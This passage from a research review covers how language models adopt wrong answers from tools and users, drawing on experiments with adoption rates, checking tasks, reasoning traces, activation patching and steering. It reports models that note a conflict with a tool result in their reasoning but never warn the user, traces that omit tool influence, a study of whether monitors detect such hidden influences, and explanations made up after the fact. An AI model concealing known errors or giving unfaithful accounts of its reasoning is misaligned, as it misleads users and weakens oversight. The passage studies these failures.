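Outside arithmetic, the tool label did not always increase adoption. When Kawada and Kellis added word problems, linear equations and logical formulas to the analysis, the label reduced adoption for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B also accepted answers from a tool less often when the task was to find the complementary strand of a DNA sequence.

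### The same wrong answer can help or harm

When models saw a wrong answer close to the correct one, their accuracy rose from 0.4% to 15.6% on arithmetic problems they almost never solved alone. It fell from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved alone, and from 100% to 40.8% on the easiest problems.

Eight of the nine models had a single level of unaided accuracy above which a near miss did harm, ranging from 16% for Qwen3-4B to 47% for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Three models also had a level, between 55% and 66%, above which even a correct supplied answer no longer improved accuracy. The minimum reliability a source needed to be useful therefore rose steeply with the model's unaided accuracy. On problems that a model solved 10% of the time, this minimum was below zero for eight of the nine models, so even a source that always returned near misses would have helped.

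This help depends on near misses being unusually informative. A solver given a faulty formalization won't necessarily return a number that is off by one, and its error might not help the model find the right answer. These thresholds therefore apply to near misses, not to wrong solver output in general.

Models also adopted fewer wrong answers on problems they were better at solving, partly because they gave wrong answers to those problems less prior support. Accounting for prior support reduced the measured effect of competence by 28% to 56%. The remaining effect could reflect the ability to notice that a number is wrong even when it seemed plausible at first.

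The researchers tested their adoption formula by fitting it to wrong answers other than near misses and then predicting the reliability thresholds for near misses. The predictions were within 0.06 of the measured thresholds for six of the nine models. A designer could therefore use tests with some kinds of solver error to estimate how a model would respond to another, at least in arithmetic.

Predictions from one domain to another are less reliable. On word problems, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the supplied answer 1.1 times as often as it gave its own, while the ratio for the older Llama 3.1 70B was 1.7. Yet on logical formulas, both models adopted nearly every wrong answer they saw. Across the whole study, the pairing of model and domain accounted for 49% to 80% of the variation in each factor's influence, and model size was a poor predictor of behavior.

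Conflict with a supplied answer could also prevent a model from answering. On some systems of linear equations, the models began calculating and never finished.

### Two messages in sequence

Kawada and Kellis also measured the effect of message order, which would not matter to a rational receiver of independent evidence. For 300 arithmetic problems per model, they recorded the answer probabilities after one message, after a tool message and a user message in each order, and after the same tool message twice.

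The effect of the second message depended on the model's belief after the first message, and hardly at all on its original belief. Under Bayes' rule, the effects of independent messages on an answer's log-odds add up in full. When the two messages agreed, their combined effect was smaller than that sum. If the first message raised an answer's log-odds by 10, the shortfall was about 4 to 7.

The later message counted for more. For two messages that differ in strength by 10 units of log-odds, putting the stronger one last instead of first raised the final log-odds of the answer by 0.8 to 4.4, depending on the model. A prior weight below 1 predicts an effect in this direction.

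Most models largely ignored an exact copy of an earlier message, though neither the researchers' formula nor the mixing rule predicts this. The mixing rule may therefore overestimate the harm from exact repetition. A paraphrase, or the same mistake from a second tool, could still count as additional evidence.

This test can't show whether a model would give more weight to a solver's output as feedback or in the prompt, because neither message was the model's own answer. The order effect might give feedback more weight. But in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B was less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, which could give feedback less weight.

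### When a tool call overturns a confident answer

In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao and colleagues tested three open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from four sets of difficult problems. The models reasoned and used real tools, Python and a Wikipedia search. The researchers recorded the probability of each option before and after tool use, which produced 84,347 pairs of measurements for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

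On average, tool use raised the probability of the right answer by 17.2 percentage points, and only 2.9% of cases were harmful flips. The researchers expected the harm to be concentrated in cases where the model's belief in the right answer was stronger than the support it could expect from the tool. They estimated this support by averaging the probability of the right answer after tool use across comparable cases.

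| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Belief stronger than tool support | Tool support at least as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 13,756 | 70,591 |
| Average change in probability of right answer | −11.3 points | +22.7 points |
| Harmful flips | 15.2% | 0.5% |

The other two models had similar contrasts. Nemotron 3 Nano made harmful flips in 33.0% versus 0.9% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B in 24.5% versus 0.1%.

These contrasts are less striking than they look. A harmful flip can happen only when the model starts with the right answer, and Qwen3-Coder rarely did in the second group. The published counts imply that in at least three quarters of that group, it had given the right answer a probability below 5%. The split is also partly circular, because a case is placed in the first group when comparable cases ended with a lower probability of the right answer than this one started with. It is more useful to look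 at the 11,521 cases in which the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 80% beforehand, where tool use was followed by a harmful flip 15.9% of the time.

Regression to the mean could inflate even that figure. If a model's confidence varies from moment to moment, lower values will tend to follow unusually high ones, whatever the tool returns. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues kept each case's starting belief but randomly shuffled the observed changes in log-odds among the cases. They counted how often the probability of the right answer fell from above 50% to below it. In the group where belief exceeded tool support, this happened in 15.3% of the real cases and 6.1% of the shuffled ones. When they shuffled changes only among questions of similar difficulty, the shuffled rate rose to 10.2%.

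The real rate was clearly higher than the shuffled rate, but shuffling can't rule out regression to the mean. Suppose a tool has no effect, and the model's confidence in the right answer is randomly 90% half of the time and 10% the other half. Half of the cases that start at 90% will then end at 10%, so the real rate will be 50%. Across all cases, a quarter of the changes are drops of this size, so the shuffled rate will be 25%, half the real rate, even though the tool had no effect.

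A better control would let the model continue for a similar time without the tool. There is separate evidence that outside information can overturn confident answers, since inserting a misleading clue caused many more harmful flips than the same wording without the clue. But those were selected questions, so it remains uncertain how much of the 15.9% tools caused in ordinary use.

A confident final answer is also a poor sign that the tool helped. GPT-5 classified the tool evidence in 5,725 cases that ended in a wrong answer, and labelled it as contradicting the answering model's answer or irrelevant to it in 61% of them. In 98% of those cases, the answering model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80%. The classifications are rough, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators in 72% of a sample, but the probabilities came directly from the answering models.

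### Choosing between answers with and without a tool

If a tool sometimes damages a good answer, a system can answer once with the tool and once without, then choose between the results. Zhao and colleagues call their method for this CASE. It measures how concentrated the final probabilities are in each run. For a question with k options and probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the certainty score is

certainty = 1 − H / ln k, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

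The score is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if all options are equally likely. Suppose the run without the tool gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, while the run with the tool gives a different option 70% and the others 10% each. The scores are 0.88 and 0.32, so CASE chooses the answer from the run without the tool.

If more runs are available, CASE counts each run's answer as a vote weighted by its certainty score. When the two sides disagree, CASE requests another run from the losing side. When they agree by too small a margin, it requests one from the side with the narrower lead. It stops when they agree by a wide enough margin, or when the side that should run next has no runs left.

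The researchers compared CASE with a random choice between the two runs and with CISC, which weights each answer by the model's own estimate of the probability that it is correct. These are the results with one run of each kind:

| Accuracy (%) | Random choice | CISC | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 53.6 | 53.3 | 57.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.0 | 40.8 | 46.0 |

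In a matched comparison across all three models, CASE beat CISC by 3.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 4.1). On the GPQA science questions, the difference was zero, but the interval of −2.4 to 2.4 is also consistent with a modest effect in either direction.

The figures for Qwen3-Coder suggest that CASE also beats always trusting the same side, which is a harder test than beating a random choice. When the model's runs with and without the tool disagreed, the answer without the tool was right about 30% of the time and the answer with it about 27%. CASE was right 37.7% of the time, and a perfect chooser would have been right 56% of the time. CASE therefore achieved only about 30% of the possible improvement over always trusting the answer without the tool.

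In these disagreements, CASE kept 81% of the correct answers that the tool would have made wrong, but accepted only 51% of the tool's corrections. For Nemotron, both figures were 71%. CASE's advantage over CISC was largest, at almost 21 points, when the model had been confident in the correct answer before using the tool.

Adding a run without the tool makes a single tool-assisted answer take about 55% longer to produce, judging by the length of the stored text. With eight runs of each kind, the method's advantage over a simple majority vote fell to between 1.4 and 1.8 points. On 170 mathematics problems without answer options, average accuracy over several budgets rose from 32.0% to 33.7%, and much of that gain came from one set of 30 problems.

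CASE also relies on confidence, which the researchers found to be high in many wrong answers. It can work only when the wrong run is less certain than the right one. If a model misreads a tool's output and becomes 99% sure of the wrong option, CASE will usually choose that option over a right answer with 90% confidence.

### More capable models

None of the models in the two studies is among the strongest available, and the larger study allowed almost no reasoning before an answer. Kawada and Kellis also ran trials in its scientific domains that let models work through the problem first, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33 of the 4,096 available tokens. These trials therefore provide little evidence about models that reason at length.

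The larger study also recorded only the most probable answer in each trial, which can make a small change in belief look large. If a wrong answer's probability rises from 49% to 51%, the recorded answer changes. The prior weights avoid this problem because the researchers calculated them from probabilities, but the companies behind most leading models don't provide the probabilities needed to repeat the calculation.

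*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested similar effects of the source label on four commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly and added a claim that the most plausible wrong option, according to Llama 3.3 70B, was right.

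The models adopted the wrong option more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a tool than when the user merely believed it. Adoption rose as the source's stated accuracy increased from 20% to 50% to 90%. In most of the models, a user's report that a tool had returned the answer was nearly as persuasive as an actual tool result. This matches the effect of "my calculator showed" in the open models, but here too the models had to reply with only a letter.

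The commercial models differed greatly in how easily they changed their answers. In a further test, the model had answered half of the questions wrongly, and for those the supplied answer was right. Averaged over both halves, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the answers from a user and 27% of those from a trustworthy source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

Opus's resistance helps only if the source is often wrong. On the earlier 100 questions, with 30 useful corrections and 10 harmful ones, a model that accepted both kinds at Sonnet's rate of 98% would score about 80, and a model that accepted them at Opus's rate of 27% would score about 65. With 10 useful corrections and 30 harmful ones, the scores would be about 40 and 55.

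Prompts that warned against deferring to the user created the same trade-off within a single model. They made models less likely to accept answers not only from users but also from experts, textbooks and tools, which the prompts did not mention. Across the commercial models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Adding such a warning may therefore also make a model reject more of its solver's corrections.

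Shapira and colleagues also supplied the claims in two positions, with the question and after the model had answered. The same patterns appeared in both, but for the same question and wrong option, adoption in the two positions had a correlation of only 0.49. The follow-up message also began with "Are you sure?", so position was not the only difference. Even so, testing a model with a solver's answers in the prompt only moderately predicts which of them it would adopt as feedback.

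## Whether checking an answer changes what the model does

A model may adopt a wrong answer because it doesn't detect the error, or it may detect the error and adopt the answer anyway. In the first case the model needs to get better at checking, but in the second, better checking won't help unless the result of the check affects the answer. Adoption rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers have tested checking separately, read models' reasoning traces and altered networks' internal states.

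### Generating, checking and using an answer

Kawada and Kellis turned each of their problems into three separate tasks. For the seating puzzle, in which Ann sits to the left of Bob and Cy is not in chair 1, the tasks would be:

- **Generation.** The model sees only the puzzle and has to seat the three people.
- **Checking.** The model sees the puzzle and a proposed seating, such as Cy, Ann and Bob in chairs 1 to 3, and has to judge whether it is valid.
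- **Use.** The model sees the puzzle and a message from a user or tool that proposes the same seating, and has to solve the puzzle.

The proposed seating puts Cy in the forbidden chair. A model that rejects this seating in the checking task but returns it in the use task can detect the error but doesn't act on it.

The gap was widest for logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and an assignment of true and false to the variables is valid if it makes every clause true. Checking an assignment is easy, but finding a valid one can take a long search. In the use task, Kawada and Kellis gave invalid assignments to each of twelve models almost 237,000 times, and each model adopted between 93% and 100% of them.

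When the models could write out their working in the checking task, eleven of them rejected at least 90% of a set of 2,287 invalid assignments, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. Yet in the use task, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the assignments they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every assignment, even though it rejected them all in the checking task. Most formulas had several valid assignments, so a model that rejected the supplied one could have returned another, but the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models never did.

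The rejection rates probably overstate how well the models can check answers. This version of the checking task contained only invalid assignments, so a model that called everything invalid would have scored 100%. A separate clause-level test also included valid cases. In that test, eleven models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on valid and invalid cases) of 67% to 100%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 53%, barely better than guessing.

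The models could also write out their working when checking an assignment but had to answer immediately when using one. When they had to give a one-word verdict on a whole assignment, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. Part of the gap may therefore come from whether the models could write out their working.

### When models act on their checks

Trials in physics and molecular biology let the models write out their working in the use task too, although most wrote very little. In 18 combinations of model and task, the model's checking was informative enough to compare with its use of the same answers. The models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of the 18. In 34 of all 42 combinations tested, the adoption rate for rejected answers differed by less than one percentage point from the rate for wrong answers in general, so a model's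 verdict in the checking task barely helped predict whether it would adopt the answer.

Gemma 4 31B was an exception. On electrical circuits and DNA sequences, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply immediately. When it could work first, it adopted 45% in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21% in the third where it wrote most. The experiment didn't control how much Gemma wrote, so it may have written more when it was already likely to reject the answer. But the fall from 93% to 45% suggests that being allowed to work made a difference by itself. Gemma was also the only model that corrected wrong answers more often than it adopted them.

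Correctly rejecting an answer made a model measurably less likely to adopt it in only one task, finding the reverse complement of a DNA strand. A model can check this answer letter by letter, and it was the easiest check in these trials.

In arithmetic, some models acted on the last-digit check, which rules out 138 but not 137 when the right answer is 127. Both Gemma models and Qwen3-14B were less likely to adopt an answer with the wrong last digit than one with the right last digit, even when the two answers had similar prior support. Llama 3.1 8B did not show this preference.

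### Doubts in the reasoning trace

A model can express doubt about a supplied answer in its reasoning and still adopt it. Yang and colleagues looked for such doubts in runs where a model had adopted a wrong number from the code executor. Qwen3-30B, in its thinking mode, had 355 such runs. It mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 312 of them and wrote the correct value there in 259, but it never warned the user in its final answer.

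| Model | Runs with readable reasoning | Conflict mentioned | Correct value mentioned | User warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 355 | 312 | 259 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 173 | 166 | 111 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 499 | 69 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 368 | 15 | 3 | 0 |

OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, while the Qwen models provide the full trace, so the low counts for the GPT models don't prove that they noticed fewer errors.

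The counts for Qwen are approximate too. Another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, labelled the traces, and its "conflict" label included remarks about rounding and formatting. Three people checked a sample of its conflict labels, but only for web search. GPT-5.6-Luna's labels matched the human majority in 88% of cases, and the majority rejected about 16% of the conflicts it reported. Qwen could also mention the correct value in a trace without endorsing it.

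Even a model that really doubted the wrong number may have had a reason to accept it, because running the code again would have appeared to confirm it. That might excuse adopting the number, but it wouldn't excuse failing to mention the conflict in the answer. Models can give such a warning, as Muse Glimmer 30B did in 53% of the answers that adopted planted search results. The other 13 models warned users in only 1.5% of the answers that adopted planted search or code results.

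For *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, human annotators read 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer after tool use, 80 from each of three models. They sorted the traces by how the model had handled the evidence:

| What happened | Share of traces (%) |
|---|---|
| The evidence contradicted the answer, but the model absorbed it anyway | 34.6 |
| The evidence was irrelevant, but the model treated it as support | 24.6 |
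| The evidence was partial, and the model took it at face value | 15.4 |
| The evidence was correct, but the model misread what it meant for the answer options | 15.0 |
| Unclear | 10.4 |

The fourth category includes the earlier question about choosing 82 items from 85, where Python gave the right answer but the model still switched to a wrong option.

In about half of the traces, then, the evidence would have counted against the model's answer if the model had read it properly. A more reliable tool would not have prevented those failures. But the audit covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often models handle contradictory evidence well. Some of the models may also have been wrong before they used the tool.

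Reading the trace wouldn't always expose the mistake either. GPT-5 classified a much larger set of wrong answers in the same study, and in 37% of them the evidence appeared to support the answer.

### Code in place of a derivation

A model that relies on code for the whole answer has no derivation of its own to compare with the result. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) compared seven models with and without a Python interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen because code is helpful but not sufficient for solving them. In one example, the model derived a minimum mathematically when it had no interpreter, but when it had one it ran a numerical search and reported the result, which was correct but unproven. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia.

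Code raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most, rising by 19.3 points from 45.1% to 64.4%. But among correctly answered problems, the written solutions were worse on average by three measures:

| Average of seven models (%) | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Step score from a model trained to judge mathematical steps | 76.7 | 71.1 |
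| Solution preferred by GPT-5 in a direct comparison | 52.4 | 47.6 |

With code, the models made fewer arithmetic mistakes, but nearly all of them made more errors of logic and relied on more unsupported assumptions.

The differences are modest, and the models with the largest gains in accuracy don't fit the pattern well. GPT-5 slightly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code (51% to 49%) and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's (59% to 41%), although o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 both did worse on the other two measures. GPT-5 was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged some of its own solutions. Code also allowed the models to solve more problems, so the correct solutions with code may cover harder problems, which could lower the scores.

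The researchers also picked ten solutions from each model that had done badly on the automatic measures, read them, and found tool-induced myopia in 54%. Because they selected for poor results, this confirms that the problem exists but doesn't show how common it is.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. They instructed it to treat code and its results only as helpful hints and to derive the solution mathematically. They also used preference training on pairs of solutions with the same results. GPT-4.1 wrote the preferred solution in each pair while following the instruction, then rewrote part of it to depend too heavily on code. The training taught the model to favour the original over the rewritten version.

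| GPT-4.1 (%) | Accuracy | Missing steps | Step score | Preferred to the untreated model with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without code | 24.6 | 48.1 | 88.6 | 54.4 |
| With code | 27.0 | 49.9 | 85.9 | – |
| With code and instruction | 25.1 | 49.4 | 82.9 | 52.7 |
| With code and preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 | 58.2 |

The trained model left out fewer steps, and GPT-5 preferred its solutions to those of the untrained model. However, its step score fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so it may have written more of the derivation without making each step more reliable. Accuracy rose by only six problems in 1,000. The researchers did not give the trained model wrong tool output, so it is unknown whether fuller derivations would help it overrule a faulty result.

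### What traces leave out

Reasoning traces can omit an influence, and they do so more often when it comes from a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions along with information about a user's preferences. One question, about a county vote on resettling refugees, came with signs of the user's political views. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked the trace for a stated decision to tailor it.

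All 15 models disclosed following a preference less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Models may also follow tool results less often, so Gema and colleagues measured the share of all analysed cases in which a model followed a preference without disclosing it. That share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher with tool results.

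Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed this second gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the models more often followed preferences from the user's message without disclosing it, so a smaller gap didn't always mean more disclosure.

Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the traces. A second judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, confirmed the main pattern but found more disclosure in every model, so the difference between sources is better established than the exact rates. The results may also not carry over to solver output, because a model calls a solver to get its answer, while a user's political views are background information that the model might use without comment.

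The study also tested whether reading the trace helps a monitor, a second model that looks for hidden influences. Adding the trace to the rest of the conversation made GPT-5.6-Luna slightly better at spotting tailored answers when the preference came from the user, but not detectably better when it came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, improved slightly in both cases.

The trace may leave out something that affected the answer, or include a doubt that had no effect on it. To find out what causes an answer, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

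### How a supplied answer reaches the final answer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each position in the text has an internal state, and every layer adds to it, drawing partly on the states at earlier positions. Kawada and Kellis traced supplied numbers through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated parts of the analysis on other models.

They used activation patching, which copies the internal state at one position and layer from one run into another. If the answer changes, the copied state must have affected it. The two runs contained different wrong numbers. In the lower layers, the state at the position of the supplied number had more influence than the state at the position where the answer begins. In higher layers, the influence of the supplied number's position faded while that of the answer position grew. The two were equal about 79% of the way up the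 layers in Llama and 81% in Qwen3-8B. The shift was only partial, since patching the answer position changed the outcome in at most 19% of the problems at any layer.

Attention knockout stops later positions from reading the supplied number but leaves everything else in place. Applying it to layers 20 to 28 of Llama cut the probability of the supplied wrong answer to about a quarter, close to its probability with no message. Blocking randomly chosen parts of the question had almost no effect. In seven models, knockout in a similar range of layers removed 39% to 71% of the supplied answer's effect.

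Knockout worked much less well for systems of linear equations, where it removed only 2.5% of the effect in Llama. The answers were longer, and the model copied them as it wrote, so it could use the copies instead of the original.

Llama's adoption rate fell from 86% to 33% when the message attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, so Llama was not simply repeating a number it had seen. But for Qwen, the unrelated number gained more probability than the proposed answer.

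### Information that does not control the answer

A model can contain information about an error and still adopt the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal states, using three models' states just after the code executor had returned its first result. Given one correct and one wrong result, the probes identified the wrong one about 99% of the time or better. Yet the same models adopted between 20% and 55% of the wrong results.

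A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but the model's later layers may not use it. To test whether they do, researchers can change that information by steering the activations.

Kawada and Kellis did this for the last-digit check. They first identified the pattern that distinguishes supplied numbers with the right last digit from those with the wrong one. A probe for this distinction scored 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 in Gemma 4 E4B, compared with about 0.47 when the labels were shuffled.

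Steering had the opposite result. Moving Gemma's activations from "wrong last digit" towards "right last digit" raised its adoption rate from 37% to 53%, while a random pattern of the same strength raised it by only 1.5 points. Llama's adoption rate hardly changed, whichever layer was steered. Three Qwen models fell in between. These results match the arithmetic trials, in which Gemma's answers depended on the last digit and Llama's did not.

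The lack of an effect in Llama doesn't prove that it never uses the last digit, because it might represent the check in a form that a single pattern doesn't capture. The steering experiment also covered only this simple arithmetic check, so it can't explain why models adopt logical assignments they have rejected.

In a further experiment, Kawada and Kellis tested whether the part of the internal state most closely tied to what a model can put into words also determines its answer. They used the J-lens, a method that estimates which words a given state makes more likely later in the text, to separate that part of Llama's state from the rest. On 60 problems with a wrong number supplied, Llama adopted the number 28 times. They then replaced parts of its state with the corresponding parts from runs in which it had not adopted the number:

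| Part of the state replaced | Supplied number adopted | Judged correct before answering | Judged correct after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| All | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The part tied to words | 28 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| The rest | 0 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Replacing the part of the model's state tied to words made no difference, but replacing the rest stopped the model from adopting the number at all. The result was nearly as clear in Qwen3-8B, but it depends on using the J-lens to divide the state. With another method of dividing Llama's state, the interpretable part carried 75% of the effect.

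The last two columns give Llama's verdict on the supplied number. Before answering, it judged nearly every number correct, including the many it then didn't adopt. After answering, its verdicts largely matched what it had just done, even when the researchers had caused the answer by altering its internal state. A model that explains afterwards why it accepted or rejected a solver's answer may be fitting the explanation to the answer it already gave.
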